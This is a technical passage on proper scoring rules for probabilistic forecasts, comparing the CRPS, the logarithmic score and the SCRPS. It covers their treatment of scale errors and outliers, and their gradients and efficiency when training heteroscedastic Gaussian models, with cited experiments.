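| 1.25 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.807 | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.137 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.918 | 6.114 | 0.469 | 0.117 | 0.422 | 1.222 |

In every row, as in the temperature example, the CRPS gives a better score to the overconfident forecast, while the logarithmic score and the SCRPS give a better score to the cautious one. The difference is slight for errors of 25% and substantial for large errors. The logarithmic score penalizes halving the standard deviation as much as multiplying it by about 3.6. The equivalent factor is about 2.6 for the SCRPS and about 1.7 for the CRPS.

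As a forecast narrows to a point, its CRPS approaches the absolute error, so the divergence never exceeds 0.234 here. Under the logarithmic score and the SCRPS, the divergence grows without bound, roughly as k² and k respectively when the forecast is too narrow by a factor of k. When the forecast is too wide by a factor of k, the divergence grows only as about log k under the logarithmic score and half that under the SCRPS, but in proportion to k under the CRPS.

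The CRPS penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence only when we measure errors in the standard deviation as factors. Standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the true value of 1 in absolute terms, but the CRPS penalizes the narrower forecast more, with a divergence of 0.046 against 0.028 for the wider one.

### Scale errors under the CRPS

Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS has this preference in every scale family with a finite mean, not just the normal. A scale family consists of the distributions G_σ of σY, where Y is a fixed random quantity with distribution G and σ can be any positive number.

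The proof uses two properties of the CRPS divergence d from earlier sections: swapping the forecast and the truth leaves it unchanged, and rescaling both rescales it by the same factor. For k above 1, therefore,

d(G_k, G) = d(G, G_k) = k d(G_{1/k}, G).

The first step swaps the two distributions, and the second divides both by k. The penalty for overstating the scale by a factor of k is therefore exactly k times the penalty for understating it by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution.

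The same argument covers other scores. For the energy score, which raises the distances in the CRPS to a power β between 0 and 2, the ratio is k to the power β. The divergence of the quadratic score shrinks when both distributions widen, so the wider forecast scores better on average. The wider forecast also does better under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and the two forecasts tie under the spherical score.

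Multiplying a quantity by k changes its mean as well as its spread, unless the mean is zero. By the theorem, for a positive quantity such as rainfall, a forecast that halves the right amounts scores better under the CRPS than one that doubles them.

Buchweitz and colleagues show that the CRPS penalizes a forecast equally for being shifted too high or too low by the same amount, even if the distribution is skewed. The same is true of the SCRPS, because its divergence for a pure shift is the CRPS divergence divided by the expected spread.

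The logarithmic score has this symmetry if the distribution is symmetric, but may not have it otherwise. For example, the standard Gumbel distribution, which hydrologists use for annual flood peaks, has a long right tail and a density that falls very steeply on the left. A forecast of the right shape has a divergence of 0.718 if it is one unit too high and 0.368 if it is one unit too low. The divergence is larger for the upward shift because it moves the steep side over values that actually occur.

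For positive quantities, we can remove the asymmetry in scale by taking logarithms before computing the CRPS. Doubling and halving then become shifts of equal size and receive the same penalty, but equal shifts up and down on the original scale no longer do. Taking logarithms gives each threshold t a weight of 1/t, and Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no choice of weights, apart from zero everywhere, gives both symmetries.

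### A derivation for the SCRPS

In a scale family with a finite mean and non-zero spread, the SCRPS always gives the wider forecast the better score. Buchweitz and colleagues do not cover the SCRPS, but a short derivation shows this. Let Y and Y′ be independent draws from the true distribution, and let D be the expected distance between them. Let s > 1 and M = E|sY′ − Y|.

- The wide forecast, sY′, has an expected distance of M to the observation and an expected spread of sD. Its expected SCRPS is M/(sD) + ½ log(sD).
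- The narrow forecast, Y′/s, has an expected distance of M/s, because |Y′/s − Y| = |Y′ − sY|/s, and an expected spread of D/s. Its expected SCRPS is M/D + ½ log(D/s).

The narrow forecast's score minus the wide one's is

(M/D)(1 − 1/s) − log s.

The inequality that makes the CRPS proper, E|X − Y| ≥ ½(E|X − X′| + E|Y − Y′|), gives M ≥ ½(s + 1)D. The difference is therefore at least

½(s + 1)(1 − 1/s) − log s = ½(s − 1/s) − log s.

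The guaranteed gap is zero at s = 1, and its slope, ½(1 − 1/s)², is positive for every s above 1, so the narrow forecast always has the higher loss. For s = 2 the guaranteed gap is 0.057, and the actual gap for the normal distribution is 0.097.

### Where the logarithmic score turns round

The logarithmic score has no such general rule. Buchweitz and colleagues show that it gives a better expected score to the wider forecast in the normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma scale families, and to the narrower one in the inverse gamma family. In the Cauchy family, doubling and halving the scale worsen the expected score by the same amount, log(9/8) = 0.118.

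The proof uses exponential families, whose densities have the form h(x) exp(ηT(x) − A(η)) for a parameter η and a convex function A. The divergence is the gap between A and its tangent at the true η. If η is positive and u³A″(u) increases with u, setting η too low by some factor gives a smaller divergence than setting it too high by the same factor. In the normal scale family, η is proportional to 1/σ², A(η) is −½ log η up to a constant, and u³A″(u) is u/2. A lower η means a higher σ, so when two forecasts get σ wrong by the same factor in opposite directions, the wider one has the smaller divergence.

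In the inverse gamma family, A is again a negative multiple of log η, but η is now the scale, so the logarithmic score favors the narrower forecast. With shape parameter a, the penalty is 0.307a for doubling the scale and 0.193a for halving it. The density is tiny near zero, and small observations fall in that region when the forecast's scale is too large. With a normal forecast, observations fall where the density is tiny when the scale is too small. When a is above 1, so that the mean is finite, the SCRPS still favors the wider forecast, unlike the logarithmic score.

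Count data can also reverse the usual preference. If a count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, the divergence under the logarithmic score is 3.07 for a Poisson forecast with mean 20 and 1.93 for one with mean 5, so the score penalizes the lower, narrower forecast less. Buchweitz and colleagues prove the same preference for low values of the shape parameter in the gamma, Pareto, inverse Gaussian and beta families.

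### Evidence from real forecasts

The theorems assume that the forecast distribution has the same shape as the true one, which is rarely the case in practice. Buchweitz and colleagues therefore looked for the pattern in three data sets.

The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters over the period from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked them separately for each state, date and horizon, then averaged the ranks so that states with many deaths could not dominate the CRPS results. On average, the four forecasters with the widest forecasts ranked 2 places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. None of these eight moved in the opposite direction. The Hub's own ensemble came first on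 both scores, but one team fell from fourth on the logarithmic score to eighth on the CRPS, and another rose from sixth to second.

Ten forecasters are a small sample, and they differed in more than width. The Hub also stores only quantiles, so the logarithmic scores depend partly on how Buchweitz and colleagues converted the quantiles into densities. To isolate location and width, they ran a second analysis in which they standardised the observations and gave all forecasts the same mean and spread, which they then varied together. The CRPS again favoured forecasts that were too narrow, while the logarithmic score favoured forecasts that were too wide. The logarithmic score also favoured a downward shift over an upward one, which fits the right skew of the death forecasts.

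Almost 900 teams in the M5 Uncertainty Competition forecast nine quantiles of retail sales, and the organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. Among the top forecasters, those with wide forecasts again ranked higher under the logarithmic score, and those with narrow forecasts ranked higher under the CRPS. The organisers had chosen the 50 by a quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, so they may already have excluded some teams with wide forecasts.

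Buchweitz and colleagues used the third dataset for a more direct comparison. It contained the monthly maximum summer temperatures that 30 climate models simulated for 1950 to 2014, with 195 values per model at each of 3,055 places. They estimated a distribution for each model and place, did the same for the observed temperatures, and shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean. They then replaced each model standard deviation that was too large by some factor with one that was too small by the same factor, and vice versa. Narrowing the wide distributions improved the average CRPS divergence for all 30 models, and widening the narrow ones improved the average logarithmic divergence for all 30. The theorems did not guarantee this result, because the simulated and observed distributions had different shapes.

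### Hedging when the future may differ from the past

A forecaster may know the past distribution exactly and still doubt that it will continue. Suppose the past was standard normal, and the future standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 or ½. The forecaster must choose a single normal distribution with mean 0. The following standard deviations minimise the expected score.

| Score | Best standard deviation |
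|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.46 |
| SCRPS | 1.31 |
| CRPS | 1.15 |
| Quadratic | 0.86 |

Under every score in the table, the forecaster does better by departing from the past value of 1. Buchweitz and colleagues prove more general results about whether to go above or below the past value. For the logarithmic score and a normal forecast, the best variance is the average of the possible future variances, here (4 + ¼)/2 = 2.125. For the CRPS and the quadratic score, the direction depends on the family of distributions. With exponential distributions, the best scale is larger than the past value under the CRPS and smaller under the quadratic score.

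Although the CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts lightly, it also favours a wider forecast here because the true scale now varies. The CRPS penalizes a given relative error more when the true scale is large, so widening the forecast reduces the larger of the two possible penalties.

Buchweitz and colleagues call this hedging and see it as a challenge to the usual claim that proper scores encourage honesty. But a forecaster who thinks both scales are equally likely believes in an equal mixture of the two normal distributions, and that mixture minimizes the expected value of every proper score. Buchweitz and colleagues acknowledge this, but their forecaster must stay within the original family and knows only that the shift is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, not how large it is likely to be. On this reading, propriety still holds, and the choice of score determines which simple forecast best replaces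 a belief the forecaster cannot fully state.

### Outliers

The scores also treat very large errors differently. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* defines a score as robust if, for any given forecast, it stays bounded however far away the observation falls. None of the three scores is robust. For a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the error, while the other two grow linearly.

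How fast the logarithmic score grows with the error also depends on the tails of the forecast. For a Laplace forecast, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, the score grows linearly, like the CRPS. For a Student's t forecast, which has heavier tails, it grows only with the logarithm of the error. The table compares forecasts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Observation | Log score, normal | Log score, Laplace | Log score, Student's t (5 degrees of freedom) | CRPS, normal | SCRPS, normal |
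|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 200.9 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 17.8 |

A forecaster who expects occasional wild values can therefore limit the damage under the logarithmic score by saying so, with heavier tails.

Bolin and Wallin illustrate the danger of outliers with two models that each forecast two quantities. For the first quantity, both models give a normal distribution with mean 0, with standard deviation 0.01 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. For the second, model 1 gives mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, and model 2 gives 4.9 and 0.85. The observed values are 0 and 0.5, so both models are right about the first quantity and miss the second by more than five of their own standard deviations. Written as losses, the scores are:

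| | CRPS, model 1 | CRPS, model 2 | Log score, model 1 | Log score, model 2 | SCRPS, model 1 | SCRPS, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 0.002 | 0.02 | −3.69 | −1.38 | −1.53 | −0.38 |
| Second quantity | 4.05 | 3.92 | 16.5 | 14.15 | 4.93 | 4.57 |
| Mean | 2.03 | 1.97 | 6.42 | 6.38 | 1.70 | 2.09 |

Bolin and Wallin consider model 1 better because it is much more accurate for the first quantity and about equally wrong for the second. Model 1 ranks higher only under the SCRPS. Model 2 ranks higher under the other two scores, for different reasons. Under the logarithmic score, model 1 gains 2.30 on the first quantity but loses slightly more than that through the squared error of the outlier. Under the CRPS, model 1's tenfold advantage in precision improves its score by only 0.02, because the first quantity has such a small scale.

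Small changes in the observations would reverse either score's ranking in this example. Model 1 would have had the better logarithmic score if the outlier had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, and model 2 would have had the better SCRPS if the first observation had been 0.02 instead of 0. The example shows how one extreme observation can decide a comparison, but two observations are too few to show which score is better at choosing between models in general.

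### Capping the distance

Bolin and Wallin make the scores robust by replacing the distance |x − y| with the smaller of |x − y| and a constant c. Using this capped distance in the CRPS and SCRPS formulas gives the robust CRPS and the robust SCRPS. Both remain proper because the capped distance is still a negative definite kernel, which the proof of propriety requires.

With c = 2 in the two-model example, the outlier contributes about 1.6 to the robust CRPS of model 1 and 1.5 to that of model 2. The two models' averages are nearly equal, at about 0.78. The average robust SCRPS is still better for model 1, at 0.35 compared with 0.88 for model 2.

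Bolin and Wallin also tested the cap in the spatial simulation described earlier, in which the models differ in how quickly correlation falls with distance. They added normal noise with standard deviation 5 to one randomly chosen observation in a field with standard deviation 1. With the outlier, all the scores led to the wrong model more often, but the increase was smaller for the capped versions (c = 2). Without the outlier, capping made little difference. Bolin and Wallin conclude that the robust SCRPS is a good choice for such data.

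With the cap, the SCRPS is no longer locally scale invariant, because c is a fixed distance in the units of the data. If c is 2 and the true standard deviation is 0.01, an observation can lie almost 200 standard deviations away before the cap has any effect. If the true standard deviation is 10, most pairs of draws are more than 2 apart. Small errors in a forecast affect the robust CRPS only through pairs less than c apart, so the cap removes most of the information about the forecast's spread.

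A cap proportional to the true standard deviation would avoid this, but nobody knows that value. Bolin and Wallin suggest basing c on a reference forecast, though they consider this problematic too. As far as they know, it is an open question how to build a proper score that protects against outliers relative to each case's own scale.

A cap makes most sense when extreme values are mistakes, such as sensor faults. If they are real floods or market crashes, a robust score stops distinguishing between forecasts in the cases that may matter most.

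### How far rankings move

The energy score's exponent β sets how heavily large errors count. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) shows its effect with five models that make point forecasts of a sine curve. For a point forecast, the score is the absolute error raised to the power β. One model is off by 0.1 everywhere, and another is exactly right except on a short interval, where it is off by 2. With β = 0.2, the model with the single large error ranks first. With β = 2, which gives the squared error, it falls to fourth and the model with the small constant error ranks first. The two models swap order near β = 1, the value that gives the CRPS.

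In the same study, Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned versions of TabPFN on different scores and evaluated each version on all of them. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a model can predict the remaining rows without further training, and it often outputs a whole distribution. A version did not always rank best on the score used to train it. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best for every exponent tested. Rankings by density-based scores resembled one another more than they resembled rankings by energy scores.

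*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) extended the comparison to 101 regression datasets. It used five-fold cross-validation, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows per fold, and averaged each model's rank across the datasets. In September 2026, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3 led on the CRPS, with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. A version of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on the continuous ranked logarithmic score came next at 11.1, ahead of the version fine-tuned on the CRPS itself, at about 12.7. TabPFN-2.5 without fine-tuning averaged 18.2.

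ScoringBench also confirmed that the order of the models changes with the score. The benchmark labels most differences from the leader on the CRPS as negligible, including that of a gradient-boosted tree model with a median CRPS 26% above the leader's. This label can mislead because the effect size behind it divides the difference between two models' median scores by the variation across datasets, which is large because the datasets have very different scales. The average ranks avoid this problem, but they don't show how large the differences are. The scores that Landsgesell and colleagues describe don't include the SCRPS, so the benchmark doesn't show how much SCRPS rankings would differ from CRPS rankings.

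Rankings can differ far more than this. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers in which the Brier and logarithmic scores gave rankings of probability forecasts with a correlation of only 0.15.

A proper score can also rank forecasts differently from their value to the user. In *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) simulated a distribution centre that uses a demand forecast to decide how much tuna to buy each month. They compared rankings by the CRPS with rankings by profit, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On test data from two subsets, τ was −0.22 and 0.51.

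Profit and the CRPS can disagree because profit depends on one quantile of the forecast, while the CRPS averages over all of them. If a tonne costs c to buy, sells for p and costs h to store when unsold, the most profitable purchase is the quantile of demand at level (p − c)/(p + h). A forecast with badly wrong tails can therefore yield as much profit as the true distribution if it gets that quantile right. Shahroudi and colleagues then trained a neural network to reweight the CRPS so that it followed profit more closely, which raised τ to 0.70 and 0.79.

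## Fitting a Gaussian model whose variance changes with the input

A heteroscedastic Gaussian model takes an input x, such as the weather-model output for one station and day, and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). In 1994, Nix and Weigend proposed training neural networks to do this, and meteorologists use a simpler version with a few coefficients. To keep σ(x) positive, the model usually outputs log σ(x) or passes its second output through a function that returns only positive values.

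All three scores have closed forms for a normal forecast and take about the same amount of computation. The choice of training loss therefore depends on how each one behaves during training and on the fit it reaches when data are scarce or not normal.

### The gradients

Training changes the model in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An observation's contribution to each step depends on the derivatives of its loss with respect to μ and log σ. As before, z is the error y − μ divided by σ. Its derivative is −1/σ with respect to μ and −z with respect to log σ. For the CRPS we also need the derivative of z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) with respect to z, which is 2Φ(z) − 1 because the two terms containing zφ(z) cancel.

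| Loss | Derivative in μ | Derivative in log σ |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −z/σ | 1 − z² |
| CRPS | −(2Φ(z) − 1) | σ(2φ(z) − 1/√π) |
| SCRPS | −(√π/2σ)(2Φ(z) − 1) | ½[1 − √π z(2Φ(z) − 1)] |

A negative derivative means that raising the parameter lowers the loss. With σ = 1, the values are:

| z | Log score, μ | CRPS, μ | SCRPS, μ | Log score, log σ | CRPS, log σ | SCRPS, log σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
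| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.68 | −0.61 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.95 | −0.85 | −3 | −0.46 | −1.19 |
| 10 | −10 | −1.00 | −0.89 | −99 | −0.56 | −8.36 |

The last row shows how an extreme residual affects the fit under each loss. Under the log score, its effect on the mean grows linearly with the size of the residual, and its effect on log σ grows quadratically. Under the CRPS, both effects level off. Under the SCRPS, the effect on the mean levels off, but the effect on log σ grows linearly.

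Suppose that 99 observations follow the model exactly and one lies ten standard deviations from the predicted mean. The gradients of the 99 with respect to log σ sum to zero on average, but the sum varies by chance. The outlier's gradient is 7 times the typical size of that variation under the log score, 1.5 times under the SCRPS and 0.25 times under the CRPS.

For other values of σ, we divide the μ columns of the log score and the SCRPS by σ and multiply the CRPS column for log σ by σ. This determines how much noisy and quiet inputs count. If σ(x) is right and the mean is off by a small amount δ, the average derivative in μ has size

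- δ/σ² for the log score,
- 0.56δ/σ for the CRPS,
- 0.5δ/σ² for the SCRPS.

The same error of δ counts 100 times as much at an input with σ = 0.1 as at one with σ = 1 under the log score and the SCRPS, and ten times as much under the CRPS. As shown earlier, errors in log σ count equally at both inputs under the log score and the SCRPS, but not under the CRPS.

### When the mean stops improving

Weighting by 1/σ² is right if σ describes real noise, but early in training σ(x) also includes error from whatever the mean has not yet learned. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that this can seriously harm the fit even on a simple task, where the data followed the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the best possible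 mean within 100,000 updates, but the same kind of network trained on the log score still missed part of the curve after ten million. Changing the optimiser, the settings or the architecture did not fix the problem.

The network first fits roughly a straight line and raises σ to match the errors around it. The mean then begins to follow the curve in one region. As the errors there shrink, so does σ, and the weight 1/σ² rises. The unfitted region keeps its large σ and has less and less influence on the network's shared parameters. By the end, its points have about a hundredth of the influence they would have under equal weighting.

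In the fitted region, σ is 0.01. In the unfitted region, if the predicted mean is flat, σ is about 0.28, the root mean square of the sine curve. The table gives the approximate size of the derivative with respect to μ for a point one predicted standard deviation from the mean.

| Loss | Fitted region | Unfitted region |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Log score | 100 | 3.6 |
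| SCRPS | 61 | 2.2 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Training with squared error gives the poorly fitted region 28 times as much weight as the well-fitted one. With the log score or the SCRPS, the well-fitted region gets 28 times as much weight instead. The CRPS weights the two regions equally, so it avoids the feedback in which the log score gives a region less weight as its fit falls behind.

Training on the CRPS does not guarantee that the network will fit the curve. Seitzer and colleagues found a second cause of poor fit, in the network itself. Early in training, its internal features vary little across the unfitted region, and errors above and below the line cancel, so small changes to the mean barely improve the fit. Using the CRPS does not change this. Their main experiments compared the log score with squared error, several losses based on Student's t distribution, and a loss that matches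 means and variances, but not with the CRPS, so the case for the CRPS here is based on its gradient.

The neglected points may be the important ones. In one of Seitzer and colleagues' tasks, a network predicted how an object would move after an agent's action. Training with the log score led it to predict high uncertainty for a fraction of the data instead of learning to fit them, and these were the moments of physical interaction. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) describes the same suppression of the mean's updates in data where some target values are rare, and calls it "optimization laziness".

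### The β-NLL loss

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy multiplies each observation's log score by a power of the predicted variance:

⌊σ^(2β)⌋ × (log σ + z²/2).

The brackets mean that the program treats the factor as a constant when it computes derivatives. They called the loss β-NLL, after the negative log-likelihood. Its derivative in μ is −(y − μ)/σ^(2−2β). With β = 0 the loss is the ordinary log score, and with β = 1 the mean trains exactly as under squared error. They recommend starting with β = ½, which weights each error by 1/σ.

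Treating the factor as a constant is essential because it prevents the model from influencing the weight, which is one of the conditions for a weighted proper score to stay proper. If the factor is not held constant, the loss for β = 1 becomes σ² log σ + (y − μ)²/2, and the best σ is e^(−½), or about 0.61, whatever the data.

With β = ½, the derivatives of β-NLL scale with σ as those of the CRPS do. The weight on an error in the mean is proportional to 1/σ, and the derivative in log σ is σ(1 − z²). The main difference is that the CRPS limits the influence of large residuals and β-NLL does not. We can also monitor the CRPS itself during training, whereas the value of β-NLL does not measure the quality of the model, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary log score instead.

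Their experiments support the remedy more consistently for predicting the mean than for predicting the whole distribution. On a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects, β = ½ cut the root mean square error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and improved the log score from −18.7 to −24.7. A Student's t forecast had a better log score, −30.4, but a larger error, 0.00117. For predicting the mean on 12 small benchmark datasets, plain log-score training was statistically indistinguishable from the best method on 5, β = ½ on 7 and squared error on all 12. On depth prediction from photographs, β = ½ reduced the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but worsened the log score from 4.5 to 7.5.

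### What followed

Faithful regression, published by Stirn and colleagues in 2023, separates the mean from the variance more strictly. It trains the mean as under squared error and prevents the variance output from altering the layers they share. A third approach has the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ. *CAAL* (2026), a study of regression for atmospheric data, still used all three as its baselines.

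Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, tested alternatives to plain log-score training on molecules, face photographs and tabular data, and mostly did not find the failure that the alternatives were designed to fix. They trained every network until its mean stopped improving on held-out data, then multiplied its variances by one constant fitted to the same data. With this procedure, plain log-score training predicted the mean about as well as the alternatives. They suspect that earlier researchers often stopped training when the log score on held-out data was best, before the mean had converged, and mistook the result for an optimisation problem.

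Their own method first trains a network to predict only the mean, then uses held-out data to fit the variance from the network's intermediate layers. The table gives log scores on test data for three of their tasks.

| Task | Plain log score | β-NLL | Faithful | Variance fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a photograph | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| California house prices | 0.546 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
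| An energy of small molecules | −2.93 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |

The mean absolute errors in age were between 4.86 and 4.88 years for all four. For house prices, plain training had a slightly smaller error than β-NLL (0.291 against 0.304). Where β-NLL helped, it therefore did so mainly by improving the predicted variance, and no loss was best in every case.

Jordahn and colleagues did find the problem described earlier for flexible networks, where σ collapses once the mean passes through the training points. Before they corrected σ on held-out data, the variances were close to zero and the test log scores were extremely poor. The variances were often still in the right order, so multiplying σ by a single constant could fix much of the problem. For the log score, the best constant is the root mean square of z on the held-out data.

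According to the formulas above, the CRPS should slow this collapse. At z = 0, its derivative with respect to log σ is 0.23σ, which approaches zero as σ shrinks, while the derivatives of the log score and the SCRPS stay at 1 and ½. But the CRPS derivative stays positive, so a network trained on the CRPS also needs held-out data.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in another field. Neural posterior estimation trains a network on simulations to predict a distribution for the unknown parameters behind a set of observations. On a test problem, β-NLL with β = 1 improved the log score by about 0.9, less than a tenth of the improvement from cross-fitting, which fits the variance to errors on examples that the mean was not trained on. Neither β-NLL nor a loss adapted from faithful regression appreciably changed the error of the mean, and both left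 the network overconfident. When the variance is fitted to errors on the same examples as the mean, those errors are too small, and reweighting the loss cannot correct them.

### How much data each loss wastes

If the normal model is right, maximum likelihood is asymptotically the most precise method. We can calculate how much less precise the estimates from other losses are by comparing large-sample variances. For an estimate that sets the average gradient of the loss to zero, this variance is the variance of the gradient divided by the square of the gradient's average slope and by the number of observations.

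If the model is right, the CRPS gradient for the mean, 2Φ(z) − 1, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. The gradient's average slope is 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimate is therefore πσ²/3 divided by the number of observations, compared with σ² divided by the same number for maximum likelihood. The efficiency is 3/π, or 95%, so 100 observations with the CRPS give the same precision as 95 with maximum likelihood. The same calculation for log σ gives efficiencies of 81% for the CRPS and 94% for the SCRPS.

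These figures assume constant noise. Suppose instead that half the observations have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half have 1, and that all share one unknown mean. Or suppose that we know the mean but have misstated every standard deviation by a common factor, which we want to estimate.

| Loss | Constant noise, mean | Constant noise, σ | Two noise levels, shared mean | Two noise levels, common factor |
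|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRPS | 95% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| CRPS | 95% | 81% | 57% | 48% |

With two noise levels, the CRPS loses about half the information. It gives too little weight to the low-noise observations, which locate the mean most precisely. When estimating the common factor, it gives them almost no weight, although they are as informative as the noisy ones. For the shared mean, β-NLL with β = ½ also underweights the low-noise observations and keeps 60% of the information, while squared error keeps only 4%.

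The loss of efficiency arises because the two groups share a parameter. If a model has enough capacity and data to fit each kind of input separately, the relative weight given to each input matters much less. Most regressions with a few coefficients are closer to the case where inputs share parameters. It is hard to tell in advance which case a neural network is closer to, since all inputs share its parameters but it may be flexible enough to fit them independently.

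Weighting by noise may explain why *Halo* (2026) found that learning the spread along with the location can improve forecasts even when only the point forecast matters. For its normal model, *Halo* used β-NLL with weights of 1/σ, which keeps some of the extra precision from low-noise inputs while limiting the risk of neglecting inputs the network has not yet learned.

### When the data are not normal

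Efficiency is a poor guide if the distribution is not normal. Suppose that 90% of the observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 10% from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. An observation's input is unrelated to which distribution it comes from, so the model must use one σ for both.

Under the log score, the best σ² is the overall variance, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so σ is 1.84. For the CRPS, we set the average derivative in log σ to zero. If an observation has standard deviation s, the average of φ(y/σ) is σ/√(2π(σ² + s²)), so the condition becomes

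0.9σ/√(σ² + 1) + 0.1σ/√(σ² + 25) = 1/√2.

The solution is σ = 1.17, and the corresponding equation for the SCRPS gives σ = 1.41. The table shows how often observations fall inside the central intervals of each fitted forecast.

| Loss | Fitted σ | 50% interval | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.84 | 73% | 94% | 97% |
| SCRPS | 1.41 | 61% | 92% | 95% |
| CRPS | 1.17 | 53% | 88% | 94% |

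The CRPS fit describes the middle of the distribution well but understates the risk of large values. The log score fit matches the overall variance and covers more of the extremes, but its 50% interval contains almost three quarters of the data. No normal distribution gets all three intervals right, and even the log score fit's 99% interval misses more than three times as many observations as it should.

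As with capped distances, the better fit depends on whether the extreme values are mistakes. If they are, the target is σ = 1, and the CRPS fit comes closest. If they are real, it is best to switch to a family that includes the true distribution, which here is a mixture of two normal distributions. With enough data, all three losses would then lead to the same forecast.

Comparing the σ fitted by the log score with the σ fitted by the CRPS is an easy way to check the model. If the normal model is right, the two values differ only by sampling error, so a clear difference is a sign that something in the model is wrong. They differed in this way on the earlier sea-level pressure data, which points to errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

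### Comparisons in practice

Weather services have trained forecast models by minimising the CRPS since the mid-2000s. The standard regression, ensemble model output statistics, forecasts a normal distribution with mean a + b × (ensemble mean) and standard deviation c + d × (ensemble standard deviation), with the four coefficients fitted to minimise the average CRPS. Rasp and Lerch trained neural networks with the same loss, which they described as a non-standard choice for such networks at the time. In their data, the raw ensemble's spread was only 0.51 of its typical error, and post-processing raised this ratio to 0.95.

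Their competing models included regressions fitted separately to each station. Those fitted by minimizing the CRPS had an average CRPS of 0.90 °C, while a version fitted by maximum likelihood reached 0.80 °C, close to the best network's 0.78 °C. This isn't a fair test of maximum likelihood, because that version could also choose among many additional predictors, such as cloud cover and humidity, which probably account for much of the gain. Still, the result shows that a model trained on the log score can do well when judged by the CRPS. Gebetsberger and colleagues compared the two estimation methods for such regressions directly in 2018, and later authors cite that study for the log score's greater sensitivity to the tails.

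In all such comparisons, the score used for evaluation can favour the loss that matches it. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction*, found this in a small simulated example with a misspecified model. When a loss does best on its own score, the result may therefore show only that the model is misspecified.

That caution applies to results for several quantities forecast together, where the model outputs a mean vector and a covariance matrix. The log score still has a closed form, but the energy score, the usual extension of the CRPS, has no simple closed form and requires random draws at every training step. *MVG-CRPS* (Zheng and Sun, 2024) avoids the draws by rotating the errors to the principal directions of the forecast covariance, where the components are uncorrelated. It then divides each component by its standard deviation and applies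 the CRPS formula for a normal forecast to each.

The formula for each direction must include the factor σ at the front, because otherwise a wider covariance always lowers the loss. Including σ also means that getting the correlations right lowers the expected loss, since the principal directions of the true distribution have a smaller total standard deviation than any other set of perpendicular axes. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the standard deviations along the principal directions are 1.34 and 0.45, so a correct forecast has an expected loss of (1.34 + 0.45)/√π = 1.01. A forecast with the right variances but no correlation, scored along the original axes, has an expected loss of 2/√π = 1.13.

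Zheng and Sun trained forecasting networks on 13 collections of time series, using a loss related to the CRPS, and judged them by the CRPS of the sum of all series. Their loss beat the log score on most datasets. In two examples, it lowered the CRPS from 0.0419 to 0.0249 (41%) and from 0.2217 to 0.2004 (10%). It nearly tied with the energy score, beating it on 8 of the 13 datasets with one network and 7 with another, but training with it was much faster. They attribute the advantage over the log score to outliers. The gradients make this plausible, but judging the forecasts by the CRPS also favours their loss.

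Roordink and Hess, in *Scoring rule nets*, extend the CRPS differently. For two quantities, they add the CRPS of the forecast for the first to the CRPS of the forecast for the second given the observed value of the first. They argue that maximum likelihood can inflate the predicted variance when the assumed shape is wrong, as in the contaminated example. In their simulations, networks that used this loss with mixtures of normal distributions came first on 6 of 12 measures. Here too, the measures were related to the CRPS or scored correlation, because several competing methods did not provide the density that the log score needs.

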